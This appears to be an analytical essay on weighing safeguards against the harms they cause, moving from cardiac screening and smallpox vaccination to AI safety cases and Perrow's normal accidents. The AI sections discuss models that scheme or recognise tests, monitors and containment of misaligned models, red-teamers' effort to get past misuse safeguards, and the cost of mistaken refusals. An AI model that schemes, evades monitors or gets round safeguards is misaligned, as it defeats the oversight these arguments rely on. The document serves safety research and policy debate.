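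False alarms are easier to count. The charity Cardiac Risk in the Young screened 104,369 people aged 14 to 35 in Britain between 2008 and 2018. *Cardiac screening in the young for the detection of cardiovascular disease* (Tardo and Sharma, 2026) reports that doctors referred 2,619 of them for further tests and diagnosed 280 with a condition that can cause sudden death. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on cardiac screening in young people* (2026), the cardiologist Peter Swoboda says that 2,173 of those referred turned out to be healthy, a false positive rate of 83%. *Largest study shows cardiac screening in young people identifies hidden heart risk*, published by the researchers' university, City St George's, gives a rate of 2.1%. Both figures are correct, because 2,173 is 83% of the people referred and 2.1% of everyone screened.

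A less expert programme could produce many more false positives. A 2026 review, *Cardiac Screening in Young Athletes*, cites false positive rates of 5% to 46%, which fall to between 1.3% and 6.8% when doctors follow modern guidelines for reading the ECG.

The British programme raised about eight false alarms for each dangerous condition it found, so its net benefit is positive if finding one condition is worth more than eight false alarms. However, a diagnosis prevents a death only if the patient would have died without treatment and survives with it, so it is better to compare false alarms with deaths prevented than with conditions found.

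The next table does this for three base rates, assuming the British rate of false alarms and a benefit that lasts six years. The lowest base rate, for Americans aged 11 to 18, comes from *Cardiac evaluation of paediatric athletes*, a European consensus statement. The highest is the rate that Tardo and Sharma give for adolescent footballers in Britain. (It comes from players who had been screened, so their rate without screening may be higher still.)

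| Deaths per 100,000 people a year | False alarms per death prevented, if screening prevents 90% of deaths | The same, if it prevents 10% | Share of deaths it must prevent to keep false alarms below 1,000 per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 740 | 6,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 190 | 1,700 | 17% |
| 6.8 | 57 | 510 | 5% |

The limit of 1,000 in the last column is arbitrary. Even people who agreed on it would need to know the base rate and how well screening works, because the required effect ranges from 5% to 67%.

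The evidence on how well screening works ranges from a large effect to almost none. Italy has required screening of competitive athletes since 1982, and Tardo and Sharma report that sudden deaths among screened athletes in the Veneto region fell by almost 90% over 25 years. Deaths among unscreened non-athletes did not change, which is the strongest evidence that screening caused the fall. However, the death rate among athletes was unusually high at the start and might have fallen anyway. Doctors were also learning to recognise the region's main cause of exercise-related sudden death during the same years. Israel introduced a similar law in 1997, and the death rate barely changed, from 2.54 per 100,000 athletes a year before the law to 2.66 after it. The Israeli researchers found their cases in newspapers and probably missed some.

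The British study does not resolve the disagreement, because it followed only people who had been screened. Its lead author said it "shows that cardiac screening can save lives", but it measured how many conditions doctors found, not how many people would have died without the programme. *Population-based screening for conditions associated with juvenile sudden cardiac death* (Bonanni, Capodici and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 studies of 1.08 million young people. About 1.4 in 1,000 had a condition that put them at risk, but these studies also could not show whether finding it had helped, because they contained too little long-term information.

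Treatment after a diagnosis may do more serious harm than false alarms. At a base rate of 2 per 100,000 a year, about 12 of every 100,000 young people would die suddenly over six years, while the British programme found dangerous conditions in about 270 per 100,000. Most of those diagnosed would therefore have survived the six years without a diagnosis, though some might have died later. About 110 per 100,000 received treatment or some other intervention to reduce their risk. If screening prevented a tenth of the deaths, it would save 1.2 lives among these 110 people, and an intervention that killed one in 90 of them would cancel the benefit. The break-even method is useful here because it shows which harm to measure next.

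### How a screening panel decides

The UK National Screening Committee starts from a list of criteria rather than a break-even rate. One criterion is that the benefit to individuals should outweigh harms such as overdiagnosis, overtreatment, false positives and false reassurance. Another requires high-quality randomised trials that show fewer deaths or less illness. In 2019 the committee found that heart screening of young people met neither criterion. It also judged the test inadequate. Of 44 estimates of the chance that a person with a positive result had a dangerous condition, only three were above 10%.

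The UK National Screening Committee's page *Sudden cardiac death* says that the committee could not estimate the balance of benefit and harm, and so does not recommend screening everyone under 39. A newer search for evidence did not change much. *UK NSC consults on screening for cardiac conditions* (2026) describes much new research on how common sudden death is and how accurate the tests are, but only one systematic review of whether screening prevents deaths, and that review found the evidence inconclusive and of very low quality. Tardo and Sharma disagree with the committee. They argue that doctors now have better evidence on treatment and better rules for reading an ECG, and that the remaining questions are about how to deliver screening, not whether to have it.

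Part of this disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is weak. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the higher expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. A person in a hurry to get home, they say, should take a bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, without waiting for more data. The committee requires much stronger evidence before it offers a test to healthy people who haven't asked for one, so a useful programme could wait a very long time for a trial. Some respondents to the 2019 consultation objected that a trial would let young people die for the sake of better science. The committee replied that a trial is ethical as long as experts are unsure whether screening helps.

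Asking the public how much harm they would accept does not provide a reliable threshold either. In an experiment with 1,018 people in Britain, researchers offered choices between hypothetical cancer screening programmes that differed in deaths prevented, false alarms and needless diagnoses. About a quarter of the participants weighed the harms against the benefits. Roughly two thirds mostly chose screening regardless of its effects, and the researchers estimated that these people would probably accept it even if it brought only harm. A panel that took its weights from this larger group would approve almost any programme.

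A panel can also look for people whose risk is clearly above the break-even rate. The committee thinks testing the relatives of people at risk of sudden death may help. Tardo and Sharma describe a Swedish study in which a machine-learning system used ordinary ECGs to identify a group with a 7% risk of sudden cardiac death each year. That is 3,500 times the base rate of 2 per 100,000, so a treatment with fairly serious side effects could be worthwhile for that group. The Swedish results don't carry over directly to teenagers, who have different heart conditions and whose sudden cardiac deaths are too rare for such a system to learn much from.

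### Vaccinating against a smallpox attack

No smallpox attack has occurred in modern times, so there are none to count. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the US government still had to decide whether to vaccinate people in case of a smallpox attack. The vaccine contains a live virus and kills about one in a million people who receive it. The government planned to offer it to as many as 500,000 health workers and emergency responders. If all of them took it, the chance of at least one death would be about 40%.

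Bozzette and colleagues (2003) modelled the vaccination of health workers across the whole country, which they expected to cause 25 deaths. They found that it would save lives on balance if the probability of an attack on a building was above 0.22, or if the probability of a major attack on airports was above 0.002. By the break-even formula, these thresholds imply that vaccination would save about 114 lives (25/0.22) in the building attack and about 12,500 (25/0.002) in the airport attack.

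An official has to add up the benefits across both attacks rather than check each threshold separately, because the same vaccination protects against both. Suppose the official puts the probability of a building attack at 0.15 and that of an airport attack at 0.001. Both are below their thresholds, but vaccination would save an expected 0.15 × 114 = 17 lives from the first and 0.001 × 12,500 = 12.5 from the second, which together exceed the 25 deaths it would cause.

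Meltzer (2003), in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, looked at the decision from the point of view of one person. Meltzer worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. His model compares the risk of catching smallpox with the risk of a serious reaction to the vaccine, such as inflammation of the brain, which he put at 1 in 100,000. The gain from vaccination is

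net gain = a × c × t × v − s

where a is the probability of an attack, c the probability that the person is exposed if there is one, t the probability that exposure leads to infection, v the effectiveness of the vaccine (98%) and s the risk of a serious reaction. The break-even probability of an attack is therefore s / (c × t × v). The table applies this formula to Meltzer's main cases, in which an attack infects 1,000 people before anyone detects it.

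| Person | Chance of exposure if there is an attack | Chance of infection if exposed | Break-even probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any US resident | 1 in 280,000 | 100% | None |
| Resident of a city of 9 million known to be the target | 1 in 9,000 | 100% | 1 in 11 |
| Health worker, low exposure | 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 1 in 69 |
| Health worker, high exposure | 1 in 100 | 70% | 1 in 690 |
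| Member of a team that investigates suspected cases | 1 in 2.5 | 40% | 1 in 16,000 |

For an ordinary resident, the formula gives a break-even probability of almost 3. Since a probability can't exceed 1, vaccination would not be worthwhile even if an attack of this size were certain, and nobody has to estimate how likely one is. The investigator's case is nearly as easy but favors vaccination, since someone would have to be very sure that no attack was coming to put the probability below 1 in 16,000. The case of the health workers, the group to whom the government was offering the vaccine, is hard because reasonable people could put the probability of an attack on either side of 1 in 69 or 1 in 690.

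The results also depend on treating a case of smallpox and a serious reaction as equally bad, although smallpox kills up to 30% of unvaccinated patients. If a resident considers one case of smallpox as bad as 35 serious reactions, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 12. If the attack would also infect 100,000 people before anyone noticed, it falls to about 1 in 1,200. Meltzer cites a telephone survey from late 2002 in which 61% of respondents said they would accept the vaccine as a precaution, which suggests that many people felt more threatened than the basic model assumes.

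The model leaves out the protection a vaccinated health worker gives patients and coworkers, which Bozzette and colleagues included when they counted lives nationwide. It could therefore be reasonable for the government to offer a vaccine and for a nurse to refuse it.

The risk of a reaction was less certain than it looked. Meltzer took his figure of 1 in 100,000 from records of routine vaccination in the 1960s. The new programme later found probable inflammation of the heart in about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated civilians. If this counts as a serious reaction, every threshold rises tenfold. For a health worker with high exposure, the threshold probability of an attack would rise from 1 in 690 to 1 in 69.

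Waiting is often a good alternative. The vaccine gives some protection even after exposure, and the government was building a stockpile of about 300 million doses. Meltzer found that for someone who had definitely been exposed and had a 30% chance of infection, vaccination would be worthwhile even if it were only 1% effective and caused a serious reaction in 1 in 500 people. Storing the vaccine avoids its side effects unless an attack comes, but it doesn't help people infected before anyone notices the attack.

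### When the base rate changes

The United States had already made one decision of this kind about smallpox. It had not had a case since 1949, but doctors kept vaccinating children in case a traveller brought the disease back. With about 3.5 million births a year, a death rate of one per million vaccinations meant three or four deaths annually. Meltzer recounts that by 1971 some researchers were arguing that routine vaccination had become more dangerous than the disease, and their arguments influenced the recommendation that year to stop vaccinating routinely.

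The absence of American cases was not enough to justify this, because vaccination might have been the reason for it, and the base rate is the rate without the safeguard. The stronger evidence came from abroad, where the global campaign against smallpox was removing the places from which a traveller could bring it. If 30% of unvaccinated people who catch smallpox die, about a dozen cases a year would cause as many deaths as the vaccine, which killed three or four people a year. People who supported stopping had to believe that imported cases and any outbreaks they started would average fewer than a dozen cases a year, but they did not need to know whether the true average was one case a year or one in a century.

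In the spring of 2021, British authorities faced a base rate that changed from month to month. The AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19 had caused rare but dangerous blood clots, more often in younger people, who were also less likely to become seriously ill with Covid. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication in Cambridge drew charts comparing the two risks by age at three levels of infection. Among 100,000 people in their twenties, the vaccine would cause about 1.1 serious clots. Over 16 weeks it would prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care at the low level of infection, 2.2 at the medium and 6.9 at the high. For people in their sixties, it would cause 0.2 clots and prevent 14.1 admissions even at the low level.

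If a clot is about as bad as an admission to intensive care, and the benefit rises in proportion to infections, the break-even point for people in their twenties was an infection rate about 1.4 times the low level. For people in their sixties, infections would have had to fall to about one seventieth of the low level before the vaccine did net harm. Almost no error in the forecast would have changed the decision for the older group, but the decision for the younger group could change within weeks.

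In April the government's vaccine advisers recommended offering people under 30 an alternative to the AstraZeneca vaccine where one was available, and in May they extended this to people under 40. The charts showed that, even at the low level of infection, the AstraZeneca vaccine had a net benefit over no vaccine for people in their thirties, with 2.7 admissions prevented and 0.8 clots caused. But once another vaccine could prevent most of the same admissions without the clots, the relevant comparison was between the two vaccines.

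### How wide the margin has to be

These cases suggest comparing the factor by which the best estimate of the base rate differs from break-even with the factor by which that estimate could be wrong. For ACAS at European cruising altitudes, the estimated base rate is about 200 times the break-even rate, so even a tenfold error would not affect the decision. Estimates of sudden death in young athletes differ by a factor of 300, and plausible break-even points lie inside that range, so calculating a break-even point doesn't settle whether to screen.

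The method also requires a reliable figure for the harm. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that a vaccine kills no more than one person in a million requires about 3 million people to be vaccinated without a death. Rare harms are therefore hard to measure too, but often easier than the benefit. Everyone who receives the vaccine provides evidence about its side effects, whether or not the disease appears, while evidence of protection comes only from an outbreak. A widely used safeguard can therefore have a well-measured harm and an almost unknown benefit, which is when a break-even rate is most useful.

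A new safeguard has no such record, and its break-even rate includes only the harms that somebody has thought to look for. Each newly discovered harm raises that rate, as heart inflammation did for the smallpox vaccine. An early rotavirus vaccine was withdrawn because of a newly discovered harm.

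## The view that a structured argument should carry the claim: safety cases for AI

A break-even rate requires a reliable estimate of the harm a safeguard causes, and a conservative bound requires a justifiable prior. The developer of an advanced AI system may have neither. Nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a base rate, and each new model may fail in ways the last one did not. Some researchers and developers therefore want to base the claim of safety on a safety case, a structured argument in which other people can challenge each step.

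Such an argument can include numbers, but some of its steps may be stronger without them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, discuss the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. An engineer can answer that the core does not contain enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion, which is a much better argument than a calculation showing that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel together in the wrong way.

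### Claims, evidence and doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they now recommend a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. The argument starts with a main claim, for example that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer divides this into sub-claims, and divides those again until evidence can support each one directly. The sub-claims must together be enough to prove the claim above them, or the argument has a gap, however good the evidence is.

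Suppose a developer adds a filter to an AI model to refuse dangerous requests, and claims a net safety gain. One sub-claim could be that the filter prevents a stated amount of harm, and another that its mistaken refusals cause less harm than that. These two prove the main claim only if the filter does no harm in any other way. Bloomfield and Rushby would require the developer to state and defend that condition as a separate side-claim.

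Anyone who doubts a step can add a defeater, which is a claim that the step may be wrong. For the filter, a defeater might be that doctors who get a refusal turn to a worse source. The developer has to refute it with further argument and evidence, or openly accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the developer answered it. A critic can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these practices because they regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers for people who write and review safety cases.

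They also ask how much a piece of evidence should change a reviewer's mind. Testers might, for example, attack the filter for a month and find no weakness. If they had a 99% chance of finding nothing in a sound filter and a 60% chance of finding nothing in a weak one, a reviewer who began at 50% should now be only 62% confident that the filter is sound. The developer wants to know whether the filter is sound, but has to infer this from the fact that the testers found nothing. In aviation, well-understood theories support this kind of inference. Bloomfield and Rushby think that AI lacks such theories, and that the usual tests of AI models therefore justify very little confidence.

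A long argument needs high confidence in every step because, in the worst case, the doubts add up, as they did when one system replaced another. Ten sub-claims that each deserve 99% confidence would then justify only 90% confidence in the claim they support.

Listing the hazards is the step most likely to fail. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents of modern aircraft have happened because engineers overlooked a hazard or wrote the wrong safety requirements, never because they failed to check that the aircraft's systems met the requirements. Their example is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The safety analysis did not address the possibility that a single faulty sensor could trigger the software, and two aircraft crashed.

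Their method does address induced risk. If engineers add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay, they must treat that system's failure as a new hazard, revise the safety requirements, and repeat the analysis until nothing changes. As described, this covers a suppression system that breaks. The engineers would also have to ask whether one that works as designed could do harm, for example by filling the bay with gas while a technician is inside.

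### How much risk is tolerable

A safety case has to specify how safe is safe enough, which Bloomfield and Rushby regard as a social and political question. People accept a higher risk of death from cars than from aircraft or trains. They also demand more safety from machines than from people, and by one judgement the tolerable risk from self-driving vehicles is a hundred times lower than the risk from human drivers.

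British safety law requires whoever is responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard EUROCONTROL also used in its safety case for ACAS. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that the responsible person may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Induced risk can reverse the result of an ALARP calculation. Suppose that a new measure would cost £5 million a year and prevent one death a year, and that the authority values preventing a death at £2 million. The cost is 2.5 times the benefit, which the authority might not consider grossly disproportionate, so it could insist on the measure. If the measure also causes 0.9 deaths a year, it prevents a net 0.1, and the cost is 25 times the benefit. If it causes 1.1 deaths a year, nobody should install it even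 if it is free, but the authority could still insist on it if the calculation left out the induced deaths.

Existential catastrophe is harder to fit into the calculation. Feakins and colleagues note that the harm is so large that even a negligible chance of it seems to count as an infinite risk, and they think the ALARP principle makes this problem more manageable. The break-even rate has the same problem, because it falls to zero if the harm prevented is infinite. Any safeguard with the slightest effect would then seem worthwhile, whatever lesser harm it did. To avoid this, the developer has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or ask whether the safeguard could itself help to cause one.

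### The first proposals for AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an early framework for applying them to advanced AI and sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would stop it from causing one, or that it could cause one but can be trusted not to. If AI systems become much more powerful than people, the developer might instead rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

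Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have written sample arguments based on the 2024 framework.

The framework's main claim is that a catastrophe is unlikely. The claim applies to the whole system in its setting, so in principle it covers a catastrophe caused by a safeguard. But Clymer and colleagues count harm as a catastrophe only if it is on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. If a control measure caused 500 deaths a year through mistaken refusals, a developer could complete the argument without mentioning these deaths, because they would fall below that threshold. The framework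 doesn't require developers to separately estimate the harm that safeguards cause.

### Measuring safeguards against misuse

The most detailed AI example concerns people who try to use an AI assistant to cause serious harm. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could connect tests of its safeguards to a limit on risk.

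The developer first hires testers to act as malicious users and measures how much effort they need to get past the safeguards. This effort matters because many would-be attackers will give up if misusing the assistant takes long enough. Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the developer can test them separately and combine the results.

The developer then puts this measurement into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the assistant would help attackers despite the safeguards. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the model also needs evidence about what the assistant can do and who might misuse it. Finally, the developer compares the estimated risk with a limit set in advance.

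A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that 200 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the assistant and a 1 in 1,000 chance with its full help. With no safeguards, the assistant would add

200 × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.18 successful attacks a year

Suppose a share s of attackers persist long enough to get past the safeguards, and the rest get no help. The assistant then adds 0.18 × s attacks a year. If the developer's limit is 0.01 attacks a year, s can be at most about 5.6%.

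| Effort needed to get past the safeguards | Share of attackers who persist | Attacks added per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 40% | 0.072 | No |
| 20 hours | 10% | 0.018 | No |
| 50 hours | 4% | 0.0072 | Yes |

The testers measure only the first column. The number of attackers, their chances of success and their patience come from judgement or indirect evidence, and they matter just as much. If there were 2,000 attackers instead of 200, even the strongest safeguards in the table would leave the risk seven times too high. The example improves on a bare assurance because a critic can see exactly which number to dispute.

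The developer has to keep measuring after release, because people will find new ways round the safeguards. It can keep testing them, or pay outsiders who report weaknesses. If the effort needed to get round the safeguards falls from 50 hours to 20, the model's estimate of the risk exceeds the limit, and the developer can strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

The attacks that still succeed with the assistant's help are unresolved risk. AISI's list of inputs for the model does not include harm caused by the safeguards, most obviously from mistaken refusals of harmless requests. To add these to the invented example, suppose that each successful attack would kill 100 people and that the 50-hour safeguards wrongly refuse a million requests a year. The safeguards prevent about 0.173 attacks, or 17 deaths, so they would cause as many deaths as they prevent if one mistaken refusal in 58,000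 led to a death.

That would probably make the safeguards easy to justify, but the last step up in strictness is harder to justify. Suppose the 20-hour version makes only half a million mistaken refusals. Moving from 20 hours to 50 prevents about one more death a year but adds another half a million mistaken refusals, so the extra strictness breaks even if about one in 460,000 of those refusals leads to a death. The limit on attacks would require the developer to take this step even if it did more harm than good.

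Mistaken refusals are also much easier to study than attacks, because they happen every day and a developer could follow up a random sample to see what the users did next. So the difficulty of measuring rare events is a poor reason to leave this term out.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending safety cases to the training of its most capable models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at a task. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

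The guidelines followed a security incident earlier in the year involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards to strengthen its controls. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August under new requirements. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI announced another pause on the day the guidelines reached Chinese readers, after more reports of AI agents behaving unexpectedly and gaining access to sensitive areas.

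The safety case should cover three technical safeguards. The first is training that makes harmful behaviour less likely. This includes fixing tasks that a model could cheat on and watching for models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. The second is containment, which requires the developer to keep the model in a secure environment and keep records that nobody can alter. The third is monitoring, which should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically.

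The rules for reviewing the argument are more unusual. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist 卜 reports that a member of another team must write a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. A discovery that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

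A dissent report is close to the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and a veto gives the objection some force. But the reported guidelines concern what happens if the safeguards fail to stop a misbehaving model, and they contain no general requirement to estimate the harm the safeguards themselves cause.

One rule relevant to such harm is that the developer should be able to trace every use it has made of a misaligned model, meaning one whose behaviour departs from its developers' intentions. This includes using the model to score other models' work. If the developer had used those scores to train other models to behave well, that training, though meant as a safeguard, might have spread the misalignment. Tracing the scores would help the developer limit the damage afterwards, but not estimate in advance how likely it was.

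The automatic pause could also lead busy staff to acknowledge alerts without investigating them properly. Monitors that catch nearly everything usually raise many false alarms, and the run continues as long as somebody acknowledges each alert in time. A safety case could include this as a defeater, and the developer could test it by planting false alerts and seeing how staff respond.

### Whether AI developers have adopted the method

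Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases, doubt that AI researchers have really adopted the method. Advocates of AI safety cases point to the long use of safety cases in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record lends little support to AI versions that leave out the practices behind it.

They object mainly to how late AI safety cases begin. In the established method, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and maintain it until they retire the system. The engineers list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the others and record who accepts the remaining risk. AI safety cases have mostly been about whether a finished model is ready for release. They give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and not merely because aircraft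 did not crash in tests. They think an AI developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has done only part of the work.

OpenAI's guidelines, published six months later, partly address this complaint by requiring an argument before training continues. The complaint may also be too demanding in places. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the traditional steps are hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer doesn't know where people will use it. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the established quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

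Their proposal gives the clearest example of induced harm among the AI proposals. In it, a model has learned dangerous facts about weapons from its training data. The developer cannot remove them all, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, using people's ratings of its answers. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds another method in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. But training on people's ratings can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The person responsible for the risk then has to decide whether to accept the increase in sycophancy.

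This at least records the side effect under someone's name. To show that the trade is a good one, the developer would also need to estimate how much harm the sycophancy does and how much misuse the training prevents. Feakins and colleagues also cite a report by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research that the second method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. A claim of net gain would also have to account for any new misbehaviour the training produced.

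As an alternative, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York (2025) propose, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, an argument that covers the whole system and its place in society and weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness. This would allow for trade-offs, but the argument's breadth may make it very hard to finish or check.

Evidence that the established method works is itself scarce. Five years earlier, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins had observed in *Safety Cases* that supporters justified safety cases by appeal to theories of argument and to "plausible, common-sense arguments". Neither measures whether industries that write safety cases have fewer accidents than they would have had without them. That is hard to measure because the disasters that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare.

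A safety case could even do harm, because a developer who sets out to argue for safety may stop looking for evidence against it. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, which collects researchers' views, includes this worry and a reply from Clymer, who thinks most of the value comes from clearer thinking. Writing a safety case made Clymer take seriously the problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Both effects are plausible, and the dissent report is a sensible way to reduce the bias while keeping the clearer thinking.

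### Hazards that are not on the list

A safety case can deal only with dangers somebody has thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, considers this a fatal weakness in current practice. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* describes developers who list worrying scenarios, work out early warning signs for each and watch for those signs. MIRI expects such lists to be incomplete and very capable AI to do things nobody could have anticipated. It would rather developers estimate the total risk to society and stop any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits.

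Aviation has the same problem in a milder form. The European studies of ACAS left out the last 1,000 feet above the ground, where the collision near Washington happened. But the physics of flight is familiar, and engineers have investigated accidents for a century, so few hazards are likely to be missing from their lists. Nobody has comparable reasons to trust a list of what a new kind of AI might do. MIRI's alternative has the same problem, because an estimate of total risk must also include scenarios that nobody has imagined. The main difference is that a developer with a poor estimate would often have to stop, because it would have to show that the benefits outweigh the risk.

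The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (not the Carpenter of the ACAS studies) suggest combining imagined scenarios with underwriting, which is how insurers decide what to charge for covering a risk. Some people write detailed accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, and underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Suppose they give one scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $50 billion, and another a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of $1 trillion. The expected losses are $50 million and $100 million a year, or $150 million in total.

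This gives a safety case a way to compare very different dangers, which it otherwise tends to lack. The same method could also cover induced risk, because the writers can be asked for scenarios in which a safeguard starts the disaster. A scenario with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year and a cost of $1 trillion would add $50 million a year to the expected cost of keeping the safeguard. However, underwriters normally have past claims to guide them, and here they would have only the story. A vivid story may also seem more likely than it is, which is a good reason to have one group write the scenarios and another price them.

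Long (2026), a doctoral student among the York safety researchers, raises a more basic objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If it is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the engineers become responsible for things they cannot control. They also specify the conditions in which people will use the system, usually considering intended use rather than deliberate attacks, and definitions of harm vary too.

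Long argues that it isn't clear how to do any of this for a highly capable AI system, because it raises unsolved questions about what an agent is. An AI agent might write a program and run it on someone else's computer, or persuade a person to act for it. The developer would have to decide whether the program and the person belong to the system or to its surroundings. Where the developer draws this boundary also affects whether induced risk is counted. If a filter drives users to a less careful competitor's model, a boundary drawn around the developer's own product would exclude the resulting harm, even though the filter helped cause it.

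A developer can still draw a provisional boundary and state what it leaves out. That may be good enough for a model that only answers questions. It is much less convincing for agents that act over long periods with little supervision, and developers most want a convincing argument for those systems.

### Safety cases as a condition for going ahead

Some people in the AI industry want to use safety cases to control the pace of development. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model was safe before deploying it, and halt development if the auditors were not convinced. Westover (2026) wants AI development to slow down but opposes this plan in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

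Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve models, so they would probably approve dangerous ones. The plan also does not address dangers that exist without deployment, such as the theft of a company's methods. Westover prefers simpler rules for now, such as forbidding companies to use models less than six months old for AI research.

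Unlike most proposals for safety cases, this criticism mentions several ways the safeguard could itself do harm. A halt might last too long, which could let an adversary build powerful AI first or delay the benefits of the technology. Companies might also avoid releasing or testing models in ways that could reveal bad behaviour, leaving the public with a false sense of security. Westover considers an excessive halt a minor danger, partly because the United States is several months ahead of China. Westover's own rules would carry the same danger, and the essay's case for them depends on the judgement that continuing at full speed is much more dangerous.

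Supporters of safety cases can reply that an auditor who finds no compelling argument should withhold approval. If Westover is right that nobody can make such an argument, honest auditors would stop every dangerous model. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether auditors would stay honest and independent under pressure.

Outside judgements of developers' safety arguments in 2026 were mostly unfavourable. Feakins and colleagues found that the published AI approach mainly justifies a release by the absence of problems in tests. Westover thought risk assessments like current ones would probably fail to block dangerous deployments. Both judged the methods in general from published material, but a reviewer inside a company can check much more.

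In November, OpenAI began to let outside organisations examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first to do so. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, interviews with employees, a procedure for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. If their agreed scope covers it, these assessors could ask for the records of false alarms and mistaken refusals needed to estimate induced harm.

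Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to speak openly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff and that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but if it is right about the effect on colleagues, it will be harder to find people to write candid dissent reports.

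## The view that added safeguards tend to create new accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems nobody can list all the hazards, and that each new safeguard adds more. If so, engineers who respond to every accident by adding protection may cause more accidents.

### Interactions nobody can foresee

Perrow made the argument in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), two years after a reactor in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and its core was badly damaged. The argument applies to systems whose parts affect each other in ways that people cannot fully predict. The parts must also be tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one quickly reaches the others. At Three Mile Island, for example, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other designs. Perrow calls accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they are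 bound to happen eventually, not that they happen often.

A safeguard is one more part, and adding it to a plant that has 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs of parts that might affect each other, and far more combinations of three. Most of these never matter, but engineers have to find the few that do. Perrow concludes that normal accidents grow with a system's complexity, "including the complexity added by the safety features".

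At Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped through a pressure-relief valve that had stuck open. The control-room indicator showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. So many alarms sounded that operators had to turn some off. Emergency pumps were forcing water into the reactor, but the operators cut the flow because they feared overfilling another vessel. The manufacturer later told its customers to keep the pumps running, but following this advice also proved dangerous at another plant a few months later.

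Most of these safeguards failed to help or confused people. They prevent fewer accidents as a result, but that doesn't mean they cause any. Only the relief valve clearly helped to cause this accident.

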